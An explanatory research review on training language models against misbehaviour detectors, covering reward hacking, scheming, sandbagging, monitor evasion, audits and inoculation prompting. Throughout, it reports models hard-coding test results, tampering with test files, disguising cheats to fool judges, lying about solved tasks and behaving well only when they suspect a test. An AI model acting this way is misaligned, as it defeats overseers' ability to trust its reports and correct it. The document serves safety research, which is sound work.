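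Phuong suggests estimating R by training against some detectors and evaluating with others that seem uncorrelated with them. She adds that the result might not carry over to unmeasured situations. A commenter who broadly agreed with the framework objected that developers can't yet find enough uncorrelated detectors to estimate R. This commenter would keep detectors as far from training as possible. Companies have an incentive to claim success whether or not they achieved it, and it is hard to prove them wrong once training has made the most obvious measurement tool useless.

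Phuong replied that keeping every detector out of training may be neither practical nor right. Some misbehaviour, such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), happens often and does little harm each time. She thinks it is reasonable to train on the examples a detector finds, because developers learn little from seeing the same failure again, and removing it would let people rely on the model more for safety research. But that benefit depends on the sandbagging having stopped, and a model that had learned to sandbag more subtly would look just as improved.

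She doesn't claim the framework is very precise. She says it replaces a "vibe-check" about whether to train with one about how well the training will generalise, and she considers that progress.

### Testing a model without training on the test

Matt MacDermott's *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* also recommends restarting after a failure. In his example of a test that is right 90% of the time, discarding models that fail gives an aligned model half the time, while he guesses that penalising failures would do so 10% of the time.

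He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds", and the first to manage it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing that he is giving the same test around the corner, and the first passer-by looks up the translation and collects the money. Unlike Alice's candidates, Bob's can adapt to the question before they take the test.

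MacDermott argues that a developer who detects misalignment has a third option besides pausing AI development or training against the detector, which is to discard the model. But this option doesn't meet Phuong's condition. Out of 100 of MacDermott's hypothetical models, 10 are aligned, 81 are misaligned and fail the test, and 9 are misaligned and pass. Discarding the failures raises the chance of getting an aligned model from 10% to about 50%, but it also raises the chance of getting an undetected misaligned one from 9% to about 50%. The first change is relevant to MacDermott's question of how to get an aligned model, and the second to Phuong's question of how to avoid an undetectable schemer. On these numbers, discarding reduces expected harm only if a model that fails the test would be more than about half as dangerous as a misaligned one that passes.

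Penalising a model for failing the test can train a misaligned model to pass it, whereas discarding a model that fails gives the next one no training signal. This difference remains even though, as one commenter rightly objected, the mix of models that training produces without the test isn't special, since the ordinary training objective may already be related to what the test measures.

Discarding models until one passes is still a form of selection, which matters most if the training ideas succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they all produce aligned models and a 90% chance that none do. If the first model passes the test, there is a 50% chance that it is aligned, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, and if two fail before the third passes, it is about 1%. Each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work, and with enough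 attempts a misaligned model will pass by luck.

In reply to a similar objection, MacDermott said that testing helps only if some ideas work and others don't, but that he would expect such a mix even if alignment were easy. He also conceded that developers can overfit to a validation test, though he said this causes far fewer problems in practice than training on the test. The practical experience behind that claim comes mostly from ordinary machine learning, where the test data has trustworthy labels, whereas a misalignment detector can be wrong in the same way every time.

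*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a partial remedy from Beren Millidge, who compares the problem to running many statistical tests until one succeeds by chance. Statisticians require stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. A developer could likewise examine a model more closely the more rounds of adjustment it has been through, and abandon the process if a tool kept out of training ever detects a problem.

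Using several tests also helps if they fail independently. If two independent tests are each as good as MacDermott's, and the training ideas are also independent, a model that passes both tests is aligned 90% of the time. But only 9% of models pass both, so a developer would need about 11 training runs on average to find one, compared with between five and six for a single test. Few developers could repeat a frontier run that often. Restarting from a late stage would cost less but would make the attempts more alike. An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposes a practical version, "putting up bumpers", in which developers build many largely independent checks and change course when any of them shows early signs of misalignment.

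### Why reward hacking is a better target than scheming

Several researchers who accept penalties for reward hacking or careless work are warier of penalising scheming. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more enthusiastic about training out everyday faults, and says that developers who catch a model scheming should probably just not deploy it. Its reasoning, which it presents as uncertain, is that current models are mostly aligned, so fixing their visible faults is more likely to produce real alignment than hidden scheming. A mostly aligned model also has less reason to resist training by pretending to accept it or by behaving well only during tests.

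In the coding experiments, researchers can check whether a penalty on reward hacking worked by running the program against proper tests, which don't depend on the detector. No comparable test exists for motives, since a model that schemed undetectably would pass any test the developer tried. Giving a model easier coding problems reduces its incentive to cheat, but a similar remedy may not help if the model has goals of its own that it can't achieve honestly.

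The distinction isn't clean, though, because one piece of evidence can serve both purposes. A commenter on the post complained that developers increasingly put pressure on the chain of thought for ordinary product reasons, and so lose readable evidence if a model really does scheme. The commenter had seen versions of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training, and their reasoning lacked the finished model's extreme repetition of odd words. The commenter acknowledged that this doesn't prove the safety training was responsible, and another reader asked whether a bug or heavy reinforcement learning might explain the repetition. But a developer who relies on the chain of thought to detect scheming has good reason not to use it to penalise lesser faults.

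A developer that insists on deploying a model it has caught scheming can still use the incident as evidence. *Catching AIs red-handed*, as summarised in the post, suggests creating variations of the situation to collect more examples, searching old logs with better detectors, and checking whether newly trained models would still collude with the earlier attempt. The post calls deploying such a model really scary and says that ideally the law would forbid it, at least without outside permission.

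### Why scheming is hard to train away

Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. He expects developers to train against scheming and thinks they should, but in *Why “training against scheming” is hard* (2025), he argues that this will be harder than training a model to be harmless. He thinks models scheme because it is the most effective way to reach a goal they have. Models are under little constant pressure to be harmful or reveal secrets, but commercial use always pushes them to achieve harder goals, and rules about how they may do so often get in the way.

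He compares the model to a stock trader whose boss says not to break the law, but whose bonus and promotion depend only on profit. Under enough pressure, the trader learns to break the law in the least detectable way.

Hobbhahn describes four ways the training could fail. He worries least about training that covers too few situations, because it still reduces scheming in the ones it covers. Scheming then falls in the developer's tests but hardly at all in real use, much as early training against jailbreaks often failed to carry over to other languages.

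The training can also succeed and then wear off. A customer might fine-tune the model on a task that rewards scheming, or the model might drift from its earlier behaviour over a very long task. Hobbhahn sees a small example in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, which sometimes lied about having solved a task. He guesses that their training as a whole put more pressure on them to solve tasks than to be honest.

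A more serious failure occurs when the model exploits a weak detector. Hobbhahn imagines a model trained to write market reports, where human ratings provide the reward and a detector penalizes made-up data. The raters prefer precise statistics and confident predictions, and the detector catches only obvious fabrications, such as impossible numbers. The model learns to invent plausible figures and cite real papers that don't support its claims. It had no hostile goal at the start, but Hobbhahn considers it deceptively aligned once it reasons about the reward and knows that the developers didn't intend its strategy. This makes reward hacking harder to distinguish from scheming, because penalizing an everyday fault with a weak detector could produce a schemer.

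The worst case is a model that is already misaligned and knows it is in training. It could avoid trying the behaviour that training would reinforce, or it could learn to stop scheming only when someone is watching. The training would then always appear to have worked. A commenter suggested using honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave under close observation, to teach the model that it gains nothing by misbehaving. But if the model can recognise a honeypot, it may learn to behave well only in honeypots.

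Hobbhahn is more hopeful than this list suggests. He thinks researchers could realistically build detection tools good enough to rule out deceptive alignment in slightly superhuman models, and then use those models to develop better tools. He worries that people are investing too little in what he calls "a fairly solvable problem".

Results from actual training are hard to interpret because models may recognise when they are being tested. The October 2025 talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* presented joint work with OpenAI that used deliberative alignment on o3 and o4-mini. Scheming fell about thirtyfold, but the models' awareness of their situation increased during the training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, showed awareness of being evaluated in 54–80% of cases. Some of the thirtyfold fall could therefore come from models that behaved well because they recognised a test.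 Deliberative alignment also trains the reasoning itself, so reasoning that looks clean afterwards is weaker evidence of the model's motives.

A clean record is more informative if nobody has trained the model to keep it clean. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* observes that models such as DeepSeek-R1 know a lot about AI training, sometimes reward hack and have plenty of room to think about taking over, yet their reasoning in regular training environments shows no sign of scheming. This is true even of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers did not pressure its reasoning to look harmless. But those models date from early 2025, and OpenAI has since found that in o3 and newer models, reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen increased during reinforcement learning meant to improve capabilities. A model that thinks more about who is checking it has more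 opportunity to keep its record clean on purpose, even if no one penalised it for scheming.

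## How to check the conditions in practice

No measurement can establish a model's motives, but a developer can measure most of what determines whether cheating pays. Honest work earns more than a disguised cheat when

λ(t′ − f) + c > (1 − s)R

The developer sets the reward R and the penalty λ, and can estimate the solve rate s and the false positive rate f before training by sampling the policy's responses. Estimating the detection rate for disguised cheats, t′, takes trial runs, because a policy must first adapt to the detector. The reward lost by disguising a cheat, c, is the hardest to measure, and it is safest to assume it is zero.

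### Before training

A developer can estimate the solve rate by closing the known loopholes and having the untrained policy attempt every problem several times. Wong and colleagues used 16 attempts per problem. The rate for each problem matters as well as the average, because training can encourage cheating on any problem where the solve rate is below break-even.

Training one model with the loopholes closed also helps, because its pass rate shows roughly how high a model can score without cheating. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a post from Aether Research, describes coding runs in which the policies that stayed honest scored at most about 60%. A model that scored 90% on the same exercises would probably be using a shortcut, even if the detector flagged nothing.

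The detector's error rates should be measured on the policy's own responses, because a detector often does worse on the cheats that training produces than on the examples it learned from. But an untrained policy may rarely cheat, which leaves few examples for estimating the detection rate. With only 37 cheats, as in Jiang and colleagues' test without permission for shortcuts, a measured detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

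A developer can easily collect more examples of cheating by asking for them in the prompt, but a policy that has permission to cheat may do so more openly than one that doesn't. The developer can instead let a few trial policies learn the cheat with no detector in the reward, then label what they write. This takes more work but produces the kinds of cheating that actually arise in training.

The developer should measure both error rates at the threshold that training will use, and should also check the labels. Jiang and colleagues first used labels from a judge that read only the attempts picked out by an initial screen. When the judge read many more, including failed attempts and ones in which the agent had emptied test files, it found 8,413 further cheats, about a quarter of the final total. Under the earlier labels, correctly flagging one of those cheats would have counted as a false positive.

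The developer should decide which detectors to keep out of training before any of them influences a run. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that what a developer doesn't train on determines how well they can measure alignment and how much retraining will cost.

### What to watch in trial runs

One trial run is weak evidence, because the outcome can depend on the order of the training problems. On Wong and colleagues' easy problems, six of ten runs without a detector ended in cheating. At that rate, a developer who ran the set-up three times would have about a 6% chance of seeing three honest runs. Even ten honest runs out of ten would show only, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a cheating run is below about 26%.

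During each run, the developer should compare the detector's scores with labels from another source, such as tests that the policy can't see or change. Both the AUC and the detection rate at the training threshold are worth tracking, because one can drop without the other. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* calls a detector "evaded" if cheats now get lower scores, and "degraded" if it has become worse at telling cheats from honest work. If every score has dropped by the same amount, the old threshold misses cheats but a lower one would catch them. If the scores of cheats and honest responses overlap, no threshold will work well.

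The post measures this overlap with d′, the distance between the average scores for cheats and honest responses, in standard deviations. In one run, a policy trained against a weak LLM judge began to repeat, hundreds of times in a response, that its code was perfect. This completely fooled the weak judge. A stronger judge that didn't affect the reward still gave the cheats high scores, but it also gave honest code higher scores than before, because the policy had begun to praise that code in the same way. The stronger judge's d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and its AUC from 0.996 to 0.810. A developer who tracked only the share of cheats the stronger judge caught would have missed the problem. In the cost condition, this failure raises f instead of lowering t′, and it makes honest work less rewarding.

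If the detector is a probe, you can compare its scores for known cheats on the original model with those on the trained model. The comparison suggests what has gone wrong and how to respond.

| Score on original model | Score on trained model | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The probe still works, so any remaining cheating pays despite the penalty | Recalculate the penalty |
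| High | Low | The internal states have shifted | Have the probe read a frozen copy of the original model |
| Low | Low | The policy has moved to text that the probe misjudges | Label the new cheats and fit a new probe |

A run without any cheats needs this test too, using cheating responses from other models.

Useless responses are easier to catch. Wong and colleagues counted a run as collapsed when its share of correct responses fell below half the untrained model's. A developer should also count empty answers, because a policy that writes no programs will have a cheating rate of zero.

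### What makes a held-out detector independent

A held-out detector is useful only if it can catch misbehaviour that the training detector misses. This is more likely if it reads a different input, such as the model's internal states instead of its finished code, and was trained on different labelled examples. Neither difference guarantees that the two detectors miss different cases, so the developer has to measure how often they miss the same ones.

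Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled cheats. The training detector misses 100 of them, and the held-out detector catches 90% of all 1,000. If the two detectors' errors are unrelated, the held-out detector should also catch about 90 of those 100. If it catches only 40, the relevant catch rate is 40%, because training will push the policy towards the cheats that the training detector misses.

This calculation describes the detectors before training. They may also get worse together once a policy adapts to one of them, as Wong and colleagues' four judges did. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* tested this with different kinds of detector on a coding task that rewarded hard-coded answers. Two language models served as judges, one weak (an AUC of 0.9) and one strong (0.99). Each had one version that read only the output and another that also read the reasoning. The other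 two detectors were probes, which read the policy's text through a frozen copy of the original model. In each run, one detector supplied the penalty, and all six scored the policy's responses.

Training against a probe made all the LLM judges clearly worse at separating cheats from honest code. It may have harmed the judges even more than it harmed the other probe, but that comparison is very uncertain. Training against a weak judge also made the probes worse, while training against a strong judge improved most of the other detectors. The researchers say they couldn't have predicted whether training against a judge would help or harm a probe, or whether training against a probe would help or harm a judge.

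This is weak evidence that using different inputs offers little protection, because all the detectors depended on the same text, even though they processed it differently. The probes read a frozen copy, so the policy could affect their scores only by changing its text, which the judges also read. Probes that read the trained model's own states might be less closely tied to the judges, but shifts in those states could also affect their scores.

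Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, got a more encouraging result when they trained Gemma-3-1B with DPO to write less toxic replies. Either a probe or an ordinary text classifier chose the better reply in each pair. The table shows how well various probes could identify toxic replies after training.

| What chose the better reply | Toxic replies (23% before training) | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of newly fitted probes |
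|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The held-out probes worked better after training against probes than after training against the classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by a probe's score encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. But the difference could also come from labelling errors, because the text classifier also decided which replies counted as toxic. A model trained against the classifier may have learned to exploit its mistakes, which would have made the labels less accurate and lowered every probe's measured AUC. Each condition also had only one run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% is four replies.

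Aether's post proposes measuring how closely two detectors are tied by the slope between their scores, which is the fall in the held-out detector's score divided by the fall in the training detector's score. If training against a judge lowers its average score for cheats from 0.90 to 0.80 and a held-out probe's from 0.80 to 0.789, the slope is 0.11. A developer wants a slope near zero.

The slope is hard to measure accurately for a good detector. The strong judge was fooled so rarely that its slopes were estimated from cheats that scored 0.9 instead of 1.0, and any conclusion about larger drops is extrapolation. Detectors also get slightly worse when the reward includes no detector, so the developer needs control runs to subtract that effect. One run can test every held-out detector at once, but testing six possible training detectors with ten seeds each would still take 60 runs, plus the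 controls. The results might apply only to that model and task.

The developer also has to decide how often to check the held-out detector. The detectors in Aether's experiments got worse gradually, so checking several times during a run gives a better chance of noticing a decline. But if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the held-out detector appears to work well, they are selecting for policies that pass this check. One way to avoid this is to reserve two sets of detectors, one for trial runs and one that nobody uses until the final model is ready.

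### A worked decision

Suppose a correct solution earns R = 1, the policy solves 40% of its problems honestly (s = 0.4), and each flag costs λ = 1. On responses collected before training, the detector catches 90% of cheats (t = 0.9) and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts (f = 0.05). For open cheating, the left side of the condition is

1 × (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.85

The right side is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the penalty looks large enough. On average, an honest attempt earns 0.35 and an open cheat earns 0.10.

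The developer then runs a trial, labels the cheats the policy writes near the end, and finds that the detector catches only half of them. With t′ = 0.5, the left side falls to 0.45, below 0.6. The adapted cheat's average reward is 0.50, compared with 0.35 for honest work, so the condition fails unless the disguise lowers that reward by more than 0.15.

Disguising cheats could reduce their reward by that much if it makes them fail more often. If open cheats always pass the grader but disguised ones pass only 80% of the time, c is 0.2 and honest work still earns slightly more reward. Relying on this would be risky because training rewards the disguised cheats that pass, so the policy will probably get better at writing them.

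The detection rate of 0.5 is also only an estimate. If it comes from 40 labelled cheats, the 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.65, and the two sides of the condition are equal at the top of that range. With 100 cheats, the interval is about 0.40 to 0.60, and the condition fails across the whole interval.

| Remedy | What it would take here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Larger penalty | λ above 1.33 | Detection may fall further |
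| Better detector | t′ above 0.65, with f still at 0.05 | The policy may adapt to it as well |
| Easier tasks | s above 0.55 | Harder problems in the mix still reward cheating |
| Screening | Can't meet the condition | Unflagged cheats keep their full reward |

Raising the penalty is the simplest change. At λ = 2, honest work earns 0.30 and the adapted cheat earns 0. But if detection has dropped to 0.2 in the next trial, the penalty has to exceed 4. Once detection falls below 0.125, no penalty works, because deterring cheating would take a penalty above 8, and at that level an honest attempt earns less than an empty response.

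The developer could try to improve the detector by training it on the disguised cheats from the trial. This only helps if the new detector still catches at least 65% of cheats after a policy has adapted to it, so the new detector needs its own trial.

Easier tasks put no extra pressure on the detector, but the average solve rate can be misleading. If half the problems have a solve rate of 0.7 and half have 0.4, the average is 0.55, but cheating still has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on the harder half. The developer would have to remove those problems or postpone them until the policy has improved.

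Screening would drop half of the adapted cheats from training. The rest would still earn 1 point each, compared with an average of 0.4 for unflagged honest attempts, so cheating would probably spread more slowly but not stop.

Small changes can also work in combination. Raising the solve rate to 0.5 and the penalty to 1.2 gives 0.54 on the left and 0.50 on the right. That margin is thin, and a cautious developer would want a larger one, since every number behind it could change during the full run.

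### Auditing the finished model

After training, the developer can learn little about evasion from the flagged responses, because the detector doesn't flag evasive ones. They should therefore have someone closely examine a random sample of unflagged responses.

If the auditor finds no cheats in 150 unflagged responses, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 2% of unflagged responses are cheats. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of finding none would be 0.98^150, or about 5%. For any sample without a cheat, dividing 3 by the sample size gives the approximate upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence.

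Jiang and colleagues provide an unplanned example. They saw no cheating in 160 attempts under an early prompt that didn't mention shortcuts, which by this rule puts the rate below 1.9%. They later found a rate of about 1% in a larger sample under a similar prompt. At that rate, a sample of 160 would show no cheating roughly a fifth of the time.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every cheat. If the auditor spots only half of them, the bound rises from 2% to 4%. The developer can test the auditor by hiding known cheats among the responses. An auditor who finds 20 out of 20 probably catches at least 86% of cheats of that kind, which gives a bound of about 2.3%. But the policy's own cheats may be more convincing than the planted ones, which somebody already knew about.

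An automated auditor is cheaper but may not be accurate enough. The language model that judged honesty for Cundy and Gleave agreed with human labels 91% of the time. In an audit of 305 of Jiang and colleagues' labels, a person with help from a language model agreed with 97%. These levels of agreement are good enough for comparing a policy that cheats half the time with one that rarely does. They are much less useful for telling a 2% cheating rate from zero, because disagreements over labels would outnumber the actual cases of cheating.

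Where the task allows, a grader that the policy can't influence is a better auditor. Running the finished model's programs on hidden tests shows how many of those that pass the visible tests fail to generalise. Honest programs can also fail hidden tests, so someone still has to read the failures, but this means reading far fewer responses than the whole set.

The held-out detectors can then score every unflagged response, not just a sample. Some alarms are inevitable, so the developer needs a baseline, such as the alarm rate for the model trained with the loopholes closed. If a held-out detector flags 1% of that model's responses and 4% of the finished model's, the difference is worth investigating, though it may only reflect a change in style, as with the policy that kept praising its own code. Responses on which the detectors disagree are also a good place to look for cheats, but a sample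 chosen this way can't be used to calculate the rate of cheating.

### What these checks can't settle

As misbehaviour gets rarer, the number of responses needed to rule it out quickly becomes impractical. Bounding the misbehaviour rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses with no misbehaviour, and bounding it at one in a million takes about 3 million. A model that answers a million requests a day could stay within the 0.1% bound and still give 1,000 bad responses daily.

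An audit also applies only to the situations it sampled. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, running more tests will only make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion. Sampling from real use helps because the model has fewer clues that anyone is checking, but those tasks don't come with known correct answers, so they are harder to audit. Comparing the two samples may reveal a difference in behaviour, though a model that suspects a test equally often in both would show none.

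Extrapolating from small trials to a frontier training run is the least certain step. Suppose a particular disguise never appears in 100,000 trial responses. By the same rule of 3, the policy might still produce it up to three times in 100,000. A run with 100 million responses could then contain 3,000 examples, which may be enough for training to reinforce. The frontier model may also be capable of disguises that the smaller trial model could not write.

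Small trials may also be too simple. Wong and colleagues knew the loophole in each of their tasks in advance, and they warn that cheating in real deployments is likely to be more varied. A developer can make trials more informative by running them at several sizes and checking whether t′ falls as the model grows or training lengthens. If it does, a good result at the largest size the developer can test is only weak evidence about larger runs.

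### What to do when the checks fail

The best alternative to penalising a cheat is usually to make it impossible. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, policies trained against the LLM judge were only slightly better at honest programming than the untrained model, and those trained against the probe were slightly worse. The model trained with the loophole closed did far better than either. Wong and colleagues say that monitoring is no substitute for careful environment design. Closing a loophole requires finding it first, and a detector can help with that even if its output never enters the reward.

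If repair isn't possible, the developer can discard flagged responses instead of penalising them. In Wong's experiments, discarding responses flagged by a probe avoided shifts in the model's internal states, but cheats that the probe already missed still became more common.

The developer can also use the detector only for evaluation. Its accuracy may still fall, as most detectors' did in Aether's control runs, so the developer has to keep measuring its error rates. The developer also needs another way to stop the cheating.

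One such method is inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompts instead of the reward. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that taught both a useful skill and a bad habit, such as code that solves problems by hard-coding the expected test results. They added an instruction to each training prompt that asked for the bad habit, then tested the models without it. In four such settings, the models learned nearly as much of the skill as models trained without the instruction, and picked up much less of the habit.

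The proposed explanation is that a model which already hard-codes answers when asked to doesn't need to change to fit the examples, so training puts little pressure on it to hard-code by default. Consistent with this, prompts that drew out more of the behaviour from the untrained model generally worked better, though the relationship was noisy. This gives developers an easy way to choose a prompt. However, they need to know the unwanted behaviour in advance, and in some cases the method made the model more willing to follow harmful requests.

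Those experiments used fixed examples, whereas reward hacking usually emerges in reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tried the method on arithmetic puzzles with a test file that the model could tamper with. When the training prompts included a hint, two Qwen models exploited the loophole almost every time. When the researchers removed the hint, the cheating almost disappeared. However, a policy that cheats on nearly every training problem gets very little practice at solving them.

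Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic has used inoculation to train Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They say it only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. They also tested another weakness, that users can type the training instruction themselves. In models trained on bad advice with an improved version of the method, typing the instruction made 12–32% of answers misaligned on the tasks where the test was informative.

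Their solution is to replace the instruction with a new token, an extra entry in the model's vocabulary. They teach the untrained model to associate the token with the bad behaviour, then use the token as the training prompt and delete it before deployment. Typing the English instruction then produced misaligned answers at most 8% of the time. In a test with short Python exercises, a Qwen model trained without inoculation hard-coded its answers 96% of the time, and either version of inoculation cut this to 4–5%. When someone typed a request for hard-coding, the rate rose to 76% for the model trained with the ordinary instruction and to 30% for the model trained with the token, which is about the untrained model's rate. However, the token method failed on sycophancy and harassment.

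Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour instead of removing it. For two of the three models, an attacker with access to the weights could find strange prompts that brought part of the behaviour back. They also compared their method with gradient routing, which sends the updates from flagged examples into separate parameters and deletes those parameters before deployment. On the Python exercises, gradient routing left a Gemma model hard-coding about 2% of its answers, but 32% of its code was correct, compared with 63–67% after inoculation. Gradient routing also depends on a detector or a labeller to flag the examples, and updates from any examples they miss go into the parameters that the developer keeps.
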